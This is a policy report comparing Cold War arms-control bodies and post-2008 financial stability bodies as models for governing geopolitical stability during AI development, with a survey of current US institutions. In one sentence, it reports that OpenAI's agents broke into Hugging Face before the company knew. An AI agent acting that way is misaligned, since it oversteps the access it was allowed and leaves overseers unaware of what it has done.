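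During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, US President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged twenty messages over the hotline. Johnson tried to reassure Moscow that he too wanted a ceasefire. But on 10 June Kosygin threatened military action if Israel did not stop fighting within hours, and Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at this critical moment. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) finds that Moscow used the line much more broadly than its creators had intended.

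The hotline also worked only if leaders chose to use it, and neither side did in the tense weeks before the 1967 war. Once they started, leaders exchanged messages so quickly that they overlooked the results of an important meeting between diplomats. Experts also doubted that the equipment would survive a nuclear exchange, although one purpose of the hotline was to help stop a war that had already begun.

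China was much slower to accept such a link. American officials suggested one in March 1971, while preparing for the first talks with Beijing, but the two countries didn't agree to one until 1998.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

American and Soviet warships often followed and harassed each other, and a collision could have looked like an attack. In May 1972 the two governments agreed on rules for their ships and aircraft on and over the high seas. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the rules banned behaviour such as simulated attacks and shining spotlights on another ship's bridge. A 1973 protocol extended protection to non-military ships.

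Naval officers ran the system. If a ship behaved dangerously, the other navy could complain through its attaché, an officer posted to the embassy. The two sides met every year to review the complaints. The Federation of American Scientists adds that each government had to give notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft, usually three to five days ahead.

The annual meeting went ahead in 1980 despite high tensions. The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, and the United States accused Soviet forces of breaking the rules eight times in April while an American ship, the *Harlan County*, was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the May meeting. A Pentagon lawyer argued that this would waste the forum meant for such complaints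 and might let Moscow claim that Washington had breached the agreement. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment.

Some evidence suggests that the meetings changed behaviour. In 1983 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped". He said the US Navy had also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had reason to praise his own service's agreement, but an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s gave a similar account. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, the diplomat heard a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had broken the rules and promise to punish him. The navies kept these discussions out of the press, which presumably made such an admission easier.

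The agreement did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet, and it set no minimum distance between ships. It also could not settle disputes about where ships were allowed to go. In 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

Also in May 1972, the two countries signed two agreements negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for such missiles. Each side could watch the other by satellite, but an image of a new building did not always show what it was for. The two sides could ask each other about such uncertainties in the Standing Consultative Commission.

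Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) records that they met in Geneva at least twice a year and that either commissioner could request an extra session. They worked out how to dismantle banned weapons, exchanged notifications and discussed possible violations. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that keeping the proceedings private had made the exchanges unusually candid.

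A State Department summary attached to the hearing describes how the two sides handled each complaint. These are some examples:

| Complaint | Raised by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New silos might hold missiles above the agreed limit | United States | Moscow said they were launch-control facilities; US intelligence came to agree, and Washington closed the matter in 1977 |
| An air-defence radar appeared to track long-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty restricted | United States | Moscow denied any violation, but the activity soon stopped |
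| The Soviet Union had not dismantled 41 old launchers on time | United States | Moscow admitted the delay before Washington could raise it, and finished the work |
| The new SS-19 missile was much larger than those it replaced | United States | The commission did not settle it; negotiators agreed on a size limit in the next treaty |
| Large shelters hid American missile silos from satellites | Soviet Union | Washington said they were for bad weather, reduced their size by almost half and stopped using them in 1979 |

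Buchheim and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, had reason to favor the commission, but the cases support much of their praise. It resolved suspicions that might otherwise have damaged the treaties, and both countries changed what they were doing. Graybeal also said it let the United States raise concerns without revealing how its intelligence agencies had learned of them.

The commission had no inspectors and could not punish anyone. Its members acted on instructions. In the United States, a committee under the National Security Council studied the evidence, and the president decided whether to raise a complaint. The negotiators of the interim agreement had failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, and when the SS-19 dispute arose, the commission could not supply a definition without both governments' agreement.

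The U.S.-Soviet commission did worst when the two governments no longer trusted each other. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and said its location violated the ABM Treaty. Five years later, the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* still listed the radar among the most important compliance concerns. Moscow acknowledged the violation only in 1989, when relations had improved. In the meantime, Washington threatened to abandon the limits in the 1979 SALT II treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Soviets Open Special SALT Meeting* reported that Moscow called a special session of the commission to discuss the threat, and that the Americans planned to use the session to repeat their list of Soviet violations.

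### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In the early 1980s the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, who had earlier negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement, proposed a more ambitious system of centres that would watch for nuclear dangers around the clock, help manage incidents such as nuclear terrorism and let the two sides discuss their nuclear plans. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how the 1987 agreement created only a secure line for the messages that other treaties required. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for narrowing the proposal, but CIA reports from the talks show that Soviet negotiators insisted on a strictly nuclear role.

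The American centre is in the State Department and is staffed day and night. A directive from President Reagan put a senior diplomat in charge and had the Pentagon supply a deputy. The Russian centre is in the defence ministry. The two centres exchange notifications about missile launches, weapons movements and military exercises, and test the line every two hours. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the line carried 1,800 messages in 1988, when it served two agreements. In 1997 the American centre handled 15,000 notifications under twenty agreements with many countries. Since 2013 the United States and Russia have also used the line for messages about cyber incidents.

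On 11 September 2001, the United States was raising the alert level of its forces, and the Pentagon's usual link to Moscow was down. A State Department official used the risk reduction centre to tell Russia that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1995, a Norwegian research rocket had set off an alarm in Russia's early-warning system. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the military. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a message through the risk reduction centre would have prevented the alarm, which is plausible because Russia's centre was inside the defence ministry. They acknowledge, however, that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a nuclear war.

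The centres can only pass on what governments choose to tell each other. Hammer (2023), in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, reports that Moscow sent more than 1,000 messages a year until it stopped sharing data under the New START treaty in 2023. Officials then expected the total to fall below a tenth of its 2019 level. The operators still tested the line every two hours but had much less to send. The line's designers also did not intend it for negotiation or for stopping a government from escalating on purpose.

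### A government agency for arms control

In the United States, most departments that dealt with nuclear weapons also had other priorities. The Pentagon had to prepare for war, and the State Department had to manage relations with many countries. In 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) so that arms control would be one agency's main job.

The director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was the principal adviser on arms control to the president and the secretary of state. The agency conducted research, prepared for negotiations and helped run them. An ACDA official drafted the instructions for the hotline talks, and the US commissioners in Geneva belonged to the agency. From 1975 it also helped prepare statements for Congress on how major new weapons would affect arms control.

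But ACDA had no control over weapons programmes, and presidents could ignore it. Its director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation at the first SALT talks. Meanwhile, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, negotiated secretly with the Soviet ambassador and told Smith about a crucial compromise only when it was almost complete. After the agreements, critics in the Senate complained that ACDA had conceded too much. The Nixon administration replaced many of the agency's senior officials and cut its budget by about a third.

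ACDA recovered some influence, but it was small and had no powerful constituency, which left it vulnerable. After the Cold War, Senator Jesse Helms argued that it duplicated the State Department's work. The Clinton administration accepted a merger of the two, and the agency closed on 1 April 1999.

Supporters of a separate agency feared that arms control would lose its advocate in government. The merger did not stop arms control altogether, though. State Department officials under Rose Gottemoeller negotiated New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010. ACDA's history suggests that a dedicated agency can keep expertise and attention on a problem, but its influence depends on whether the president wants its advice.

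### Nuclear arms control after New START

The treaties that these bodies served eventually reduced the danger considerably. Arbatov (2019) argues in *Nuclear Deterrence* that SALT only redirected the arms race. The agreements from 1991 onwards, however, cut the permitted number of strategic warheads about sixfold and reduced the average number on each missile or bomber from five to two. Arbatov calculates that by 2019 an attacker would have had to use more weapons than it could destroy, so a first strike would have left it worse off.

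New START, the last of these treaties, expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry ended the limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads for each side and the commission that had taken over the work of the Standing Consultative Commission. Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while the two held talks.

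Those talks made little progress. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the newspaper that the two countries were not discussing the subject. At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

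In November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It was unusual for all three leaders to meet, but their shared statement doesn't limit any weapons. AI is advancing while the two largest nuclear powers have no treaty limiting their arsenals.

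### How far does the nuclear comparison apply to AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can help even where the two technologies differ, because it is useful to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This is a reasonable argument for studying the history, but a weak one for copying a particular institution, such as an "IAEA for AI".

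The Baruch Plan is the clearest warning for AI agreements. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. They see no similar understanding between the major powers about AI. If Washington proposed a freeze on AI development while American models were ahead, Beijing could object much as Gromyko did to the Baruch Plan in 1946.

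The smaller bodies are more encouraging. The navies kept meeting after the invasion of Afghanistan, and the risk reduction centres kept working after the invasion of Ukraine, because each dealt with a practical danger that both governments wanted to avoid. This supports having a similar channel for AI incidents. But the sample is very small, and the world may have avoided nuclear war partly by luck. Hatz notes that *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) similarly warns about drawing conclusions from one case.

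The comparison is weakest on verification. The IAEA can audit plutonium because removing a kilogram leaves the stockpile a kilogram short. But a spy can copy a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) without removing the original, so an audit would find nothing missing. The chips that train AI models are easier to count. Hatz describes Mauricio Baker's argument that inspectors might be able to verify an AI treaty by focusing on this hardware. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz also cites, note that chips don't emit radiation that would help inspectors find them, and that controls on chips may not help much once someone has released a model's weights.

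Governments also owned the missiles they negotiated over. A Soviet commissioner could promise to dismantle 41 launchers because the Soviet state controlled them. But private companies build frontier AI, and a government may not know what their models have done. Even OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Finally, nuclear forces changed slowly enough for diplomats to keep up. The commission in Geneva took more than three years to settle the question of the new Soviet silos, and the strategic balance did not shift much in that time. By Raschka's measure, the American lead in AI is only about three months, so the balance could change between two meetings of such a commission.

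## How did finance get bodies in charge of stability, and could AI copy them?

Finance is a closer precedent than nuclear weapons for a gap in institutions' responsibilities. Before 2008 there were many financial regulators, but hardly any were responsible for watching the system as a whole. After that year's crisis, governments set up bodies to do this, including the Financial Stability Board (FSB) internationally and the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States. Both have helped regulators work together but have little power of their own. In 2023 Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a similar board for AI. Such a board would suit dangers that every government wants to avoid, but Bremmer and Suleyman left the rivalry between the United States and China mainly to a separate arrangement.

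### How AIG's risks fell between regulators

AIG was one of the world's largest insurers. American state regulators supervised its insurance companies and checked that each could pay its policyholders. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that supervised savings banks, oversaw the parent company because AIG owned a small savings bank.

The greatest danger came from AIG Financial Products, a unit that sold credit default swaps. These work much like insurance on a bond, with the buyer paying a regular fee and the seller covering the loss if the bond fails. The law did not treat swaps as insurance, so state regulators did not make AIG hold reserves against them. A law passed in 2000 had also exempted most swaps from oversight by the agencies that regulated securities and futures markets.

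By 2007 AIG had sold protection on nearly $80 billion of securities linked largely to American mortgages. Its contracts required it to hand over cash as collateral if those securities lost value or its own credit rating fell. If a bank had protection on $100 million of bonds and their market price dropped to $70 million, it could demand up to $30 million immediately, even if the bonds had not missed a payment. In September 2008 many banks made such demands at the same time, and AIG ran out of cash. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

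A supervisor looking at any one of those banks would have seen a cautious institution that had insured its bonds. Only someone who counted how many banks relied on the same insurer could have seen the problem, and no regulator had that job. The thrift agency did have authority over the parent company but used it badly, so part of the blame belongs to that agency, and a new body would not have fixed that failure.

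Supervision of the whole financial system is called macroprudential, while supervision of single firms is called microprudential. The two can require opposite actions. A bank that sells risky assets in a bad market makes itself safer, but if all banks sell at once, prices collapse and all of them may end up weaker.

### The Financial Stability Board

In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, turned an existing forum of financial officials into the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Its charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012) commits it to looking for weaknesses in the global financial system, coordinating the work of national authorities and checking whether members do what they have agreed to do. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, as well as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The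 charter lists American, Chinese and Russian authorities among the members.

The FSB has a mandate and the right members, but no power to compel them. It decides by consensus, so one member can block a decision. Under Article 23, its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Members promise to accept periodic reviews by their peers, which can embarrass a government but not punish it. UNSW's *FSB publishes peer review of the United States* describes one in which the peers praised American progress on system-wide oversight but noted that the country's regulation remained complex and fragmented.

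The FSB's list of systemically important banks shows how a body without legal power can affect behaviour. A committee of bank supervisors scores large banks on indicators such as size and links to other banks. The FSB publishes the names of those whose failure could endanger the financial system and sorts them into tiers. National regulators make banks in higher tiers hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

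The Financial Stability Board's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) names 29 banks, five of them Chinese. Qi (2025) reports in *China's ICBC Gets Global Systematically Important Bank Upgrade* that Industrial and Commercial Bank of China became the first of the five to reach the third bucket. Moving from the second bucket to the third raises a bank's extra capital requirement from 1.5% to 2% of its risk-weighted assets. Chinese and American officials therefore help run a system that imposes costs on their own largest banks, even while their governments fight over trade and technology.

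But the system depends on national regulators. In *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (November 2026), the Financial Stability Board acknowledged that progress towards the G20's goals for cheaper and faster international payments would depend on what individual jurisdictions did. Business can also move away from the firms that regulators watch most closely. According to the Board, finance outside banks grew twice as fast as banking in 2024, reaching $256.8 trillion.

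### The American council

The US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010. Its ten voting members are the Treasury secretary, who chairs it; the heads of eight financial regulators; and an independent insurance expert. Five other members have no vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). A separate Office of Financial Research collects data for the council. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* explains that officials had discovered during the 2008 financial crisis that they knew too little about finance outside ordinary banks.

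If the council finds a danger, it can recommend action to the agency responsible, or to Congress if no agency has the authority, but it is not itself a regulator. Its strongest power is to designate a nonbank company as systemically important, which puts the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Designation takes a two-thirds vote that must include the Treasury secretary, who therefore has a veto.

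The council has designated four such companies, and none still has the label:

| Company | Designated | Ended | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council withdrew it |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | The council withdrew it after the company sold $272 billion of assets |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council withdrew it, although the company's total assets had grown |
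| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court found the designation arbitrary and capricious |

GE Capital responded much as Congress had hoped, by becoming smaller and less reliant on short-term borrowing. The other cases are less encouraging. The Federal Reserve never finished the special rules for designated companies, so none of the four had to follow them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that choosing so few companies made the policy hard to defend, since each could complain that its competitors had not been designated.

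### How the new bodies did in 2020 and 2023

When the pandemic spread in March 2020, investors around the world rushed to turn their holdings into cash. Even the market for US government bonds, normally one of the easiest to sell in, stopped working properly. The Federal Reserve bought roughly $1 trillion of these bonds within about a month and lent money to support money-market funds, which many people and companies use like bank accounts. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) could help its members share information, but it had no money to lend.

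The trouble in money-market funds was especially awkward for the American council. These funds had suffered a run in 2008, and in 2012 they were the subject of the only formal recommendation the council has made to a regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the funds, then allowed some of them to charge fees or suspend withdrawals if their easily sold assets fell below a threshold. Although the council had identified the right danger, this remedy gave investors a reason in March 2020 to leave before a fund reached the threshold.

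In 2022 the council warned about the danger that rising interest rates posed to banks, in a text box on page 38 of its annual report. According to the Congressional Research Service, regulators took no public action before the following spring, when three of the four largest bank failures in American history occurred, largely because of interest rates. The council's annual reports mention so many dangers that readers get little sense of which are urgent.

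Credit Suisse, one of the banks on the FSB's list, also collapsed that spring. The Swiss authorities had prepared a plan for restructuring it along lines the FSB had promoted, but they instead arranged a hurried takeover by its rival UBS, with government support.

Neither episode became a crisis like the one in 2008. Banks had more capital, and officials already knew whom to call, which the Congressional Research Service counts in the council's favour. But the effect of these bodies is hard to separate from that of money from central banks and stricter national rules. The service also notes that since 2020 smaller groups of council members have handled several problems outside the council, perhaps because fifteen people are too many for the work.

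### Politics and the American council

The Treasury secretary's role makes the American council vulnerable to changes of government. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the council issued guidance that made designating a company a last resort. The Biden administration removed the hurdles this guidance had created in 2023. In March 2026 the council proposed restoring much of the 2019 approach, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform's *FSOC’s Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Designations Undermines its Ability* (2026) objected that this would weaken the council's authority over large insurers, mortgage lenders and private credit firms. The council also set up two committees on climate risk under one Treasury secretary and disbanded them under another.

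Its source of information, the Office of Financial Research, has shrunk too. U.S. Treasury figures show the office's staff falling from 189 in the 2025 financial year to 72 in 2026, and its budget falling from $100.5 million in 2025 to a planned $62.0 million in 2027.

The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the oversight council's designations committee had not met between December 2019 and July 2024, though its charter required quarterly meetings. The oversight council said it had no company to consider. The auditors accepted this because other committees were still looking for threats, and they suggested changing the charter. Still, the committee is a weak safeguard if nobody is choosing companies for it to consider.

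The council still meets regularly. In July 2026 it heard about its AI group's work and an exercise on geopolitical risk, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). But its members are financial officials whose remit is to protect the American financial system from geopolitical shocks, and they have no authority to prevent the conflicts that would cause them.

### Financial regulators confront frontier AI

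The FSB reached the same boundary in 2026. Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair and governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief members on its Claude Mythos Preview model, which had found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic agreed, according to National Technology News' *Global regulators seek Anthropic briefing over AI cyber threats*. So a private company was willing to discuss a dangerous capability with a body whose members include Chinese authorities.

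In August Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks enough to damage confidence across the financial system. According to Out-Law News, he warned that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of such models. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) called on governments to support safe release but said only that the board would consider what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". The FSB can advise banks on recovering from an AI-assisted attack, but it has no mandate to examine whether the model used in the attack has also shifted the military balance.

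### The Geotechnology Stability Board

Bremmer founded the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group. Suleyman co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was running another AI company, Inflection, in August 2023, when the magazine *Foreign Affairs* published their article. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) argued that AI was both too powerful to govern easily and too useful to ban. AI improves quickly, spreads at little cost and has both military and civilian uses. Private companies also control much of it, so an agreement among governments alone would leave out the people who know most about the models.

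They called their answer "technoprudentialism", by analogy with macroprudential supervision. Its aim would be to find and reduce AI's risks to global stability without giving up its benefits. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) sets out the three arrangements they wanted:

| Proposal | Existing model | Main job | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence | The UN's climate science panel | Establish facts, assess risks and forecast developments | An independent scientific body convened by the UN |
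| Geotechnology Stability Board | The FSB and central banks | Find weaknesses, coordinate action and respond to AI crises | Technical experts, supported by national regulators and standard-setting bodies, working closely with companies |
| Arms-control-style regime | US-Soviet arms control | Prevent an all-out race and the spread of the most dangerous systems, partly by monitoring chips and data centres | The United States, China and their largest technology companies |

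The Geotechnology Stability Board would "maintain geopolitical stability amid rapid AI-driven change", in Bremmer and Suleyman's words. It would deal directly with the largest AI companies, much as regulators deal with systemically important banks, and stop them from moving to countries with weaker rules. If someone published an extremely dangerous model, the board should be able to remove it or direct national authorities to do so.

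Bremmer and Suleyman do not specify which governments would have seats, how the board would vote or who would pay for it. They want companies to join negotiations and sign agreements, while states keep a final veto. Suleyman had an obvious interest in giving companies this role, although the article warns that they could use it to bend the rules in their favour.

The article argues that the world needs such a board, which implies that none existed. That is narrower than the claim, for which the article is often a starting point, that nobody is responsible for geopolitical stability during AI development. The "dangerous void" the article explicitly names is in responsibility for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Its companion article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*, "Building Blocks for AI Governance" (2023), doesn't mention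 the board. It offers five principles: rules should be precautionary, agile, inclusive, hard to evade and targeted at particular risks.

Eurasia Group justifies the board by the danger that AI will spread to criminals, rogue governments and other dangerous users, and leaves the arms-control regime to contain a race between the leading powers. Despite its name, then, the board would not have the main responsibility for the balance between the great powers. If governments created it as proposed, it could help with an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but addressing a Chinese fear of permanent American dominance would mostly fall to others.

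Its power to remove models would also make it stronger than the FSB, which cannot order a bank to do anything. But that power would be hard to use. Deleting a model from a website does not delete the copies people have already made. And as of December 2026, the strongest downloadable model is Chinese, so ordering its removal could itself start a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

Governments have since done more with the scientific panel than with the Geotechnology Stability Board, which remains a proposal. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, which Bremmer and Suleyman wrote with Cuéllar, Dario Amodei and others, outlined a panel to inform policymakers and the public. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly approved the terms for an independent scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance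 Report 2025* (2025). The UN panel resembles the first of the three proposals.

### Would a finance-style board work between rivals?

Eurasia Group's argument for copying finance, in *Technoprudentialism* (2023), depends on the claim that macroprudential bodies work "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises financial stability as a public good. Eurasia Group expects AI governance to work the same way. But the American council's priorities have changed with the party in power, which partly contradicts the claim.

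The FSB fits the description better, but it has the advantage of being able to leave disputes between governments to others. When the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, they made that decision outside the FSB, which could go on discussing bank capital. An AI board for geopolitical stability would lack this advantage, because such disputes would be its subject.

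The interests of its members would differ too. When banks collapse in New York, Chinese exporters lose customers and Chinese banks lose money, so Beijing has good reasons to help prevent it. But a sudden American lead in AI might hurt China and benefit the United States. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that both governments saw AI as a zero-sum game, though they hoped that a shared fear of terrorists getting powerful systems, or of humans losing control of them, would still bring the two together. That fear could plausibly lead them to cooperate against those dangers, but it doesn't give either government a reason to protect the other's position.

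Finance also has a remedy for panic. Suppose a bank has ten depositors with $10 each. Its loans will repay $100 if it waits, but would fetch only $60 if sold today. If all the depositors wait, they all get their money. But a depositor who expects the others to withdraw should hurry, because the money will run out after the sixth withdrawal. A central bank can stop the run by lending the bank $100 against its loans, because depositors who know the money is there have no reason to rush.

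This resembles Schelling's account of a nuclear crisis, in which each side may attack because it expects the other to. But a central bank can create as much of its own currency as depositors want, while no AI board could create security for a state that was falling behind. The nearest equivalent would be access to the leader's models or computing power, which the board could offer only if the leader agreed to share, so Aarne and Petrie's "big ask" would still have to come from the US or Chinese government.

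The FSB also had national supervisors to coordinate, who could already demand a bank's accounts, send in inspectors and withdraw its licence. Bailey's warning about missing protocols suggests that many countries have no equivalent supervisors for frontier AI, so an international board would have little to coordinate until governments gave their own agencies such powers.

The Financial Action Task Force is a tougher financial model. It sets standards against money laundering, reviews how well countries meet them and publishes lists of those that fall short. It isn't based on a treaty, but being listed can hurt a country because foreign banks become more cautious about doing business there. In Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that AI governance should learn from the task force rather than from nuclear arms control.

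An AI version might warn suppliers against selling chips or access to advanced models to a country that ignored agreed safety rules. That could pressure countries that depend on foreign technology. The two states whose rivalry causes the most concern would be much harder to pressure, because two countries hold about 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026).

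## Which national bodies hold part of the job today?

Many government offices in the United States, China, Britain and the European Union work on AI and security, but none is publicly charged with keeping relations between rival states stable while AI advances. The US National Security Council and the Chinese Communist Party's commissions come closest, because they can take up any security question their leaders choose. Most of the others have narrower jobs, such as gaining a military advantage, controlling chip exports or testing models.

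American offices with "super intelligence" in their names deal with AI in general, not only with the superintelligence that Katzke and Futerman discuss. In September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### The White House

Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to advise the president on combining domestic, foreign and military policy. The president chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the Treasury. Its current rules are in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025). The national security adviser leads the staff, whose purposes include helping the president "resolve major conflicts among departments and agencies".

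Suppose the State Department wanted to give China advance notice of a large military AI exercise, and the Pentagon objected. Lower committees would study the idea and pass it to the Principals Committee, which consists mainly of cabinet members. That committee can act only if every voting member present either backs the same option or abstains. The Pentagon could not block the proposal in that committee, because a formal objection would send the question up to the National Security Council. But the national security adviser sets the agenda and could keep the proposal off it.

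The commerce secretary, whose department controls chip exports, and the president's science adviser are not on the list of members. They attend if the national security adviser invites them.

The council has also lost staff. ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) reported in June that cuts to the council had left fewer experts to shape Iran policy and that the administration had bypassed structured planning between departments. The same month, Geo News' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026) reported that some sources thought staff changes could give Secretary of State Marco Rubio tighter control of the council's daily work. In August, *White House national security official to depart administration* (Slattery, 2026) reported that Andy Baker, a deputy national security adviser, was also leaving.

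Rubio formally became national security adviser in September while remaining secretary of state, according to *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (Curtis, 2026). Henry Kissinger held both posts from 1973 to 1975. The council's rules require the adviser to represent other officials' views accurately, which is harder for someone who also runs one of the departments involved in a dispute. In the example above, Rubio could easily get his department's proposal onto the agenda, but he would also be refereeing the dispute over it.

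Day-to-day coordination of AI policy has depended on individuals. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, coordinated the departments' work on AI for eight months before staff upheavals left a gap.

In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its other members. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the force had 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due around February 2027. The force brings the right American officials together, but Trump described its task as making sure "that America continues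 to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protecting Americans' interests, according to *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (ABC News, 2026). Clayton's report could cover the danger of war with China, but Trump's description doesn't require it to.

The White House science office, which Congress created in 1976, advises the president on science and technology. It helped write *Winning the Race*, the administration's AI plan of July 2025. Its director helps plan the computing facilities that the military and intelligence agencies need for AI. The office could explain to the president how fast a Chinese laboratory might catch up, but it has no role in reassuring China.

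### The State Department

In a 1998 law, Congress abolished the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and gave an under secretary of state the job of assisting with arms control, non-proliferation and international security. The law allows this official to attend National Security Council meetings as the president's senior adviser on arms control. It is probably the best legal basis in the US government for negotiating restraint with a rival, though it does not mention AI.

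The US State Department reorganised in 2025 and dismissed more than 1,300 employees in the United States. Its Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability became part of a larger Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats took on the hostile use of technologies such as AI and cyberweapons. Specialists in AI and specialists in arms control therefore work in separate bureaus, although both bureaus report to the same under secretary.

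The department's written task on AI has changed between two presidential memoranda. In October 2024 the Biden White House ordered it to write a strategy for international AI norms, including "guidance on engaging with competitors". The strategy was due in 120 days, a month after Biden left office. In June 2026 Trump rescinded that memorandum and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the department to write a strategy for working with allies and partners against threats from foreign AI. The public text does not direct the department to engage with rivals.

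The change from Biden's order to Trump's memorandum is smaller than it looks. Biden's order was mainly about safety, human rights and democratic values, and its instruction to write guidance on competitors fell well short of a mandate for stability. Trump's memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which might contain instructions on China. His administration talks to Beijing about AI regardless of what its memoranda require.

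### The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has to deter attacks on the United States and win wars if deterrence fails. It contributes to strategic stability by keeping American nuclear forces able to survive a first strike. Its orders on AI, however, focus on speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The memorandum gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change how they buy AI so that they can get the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers.

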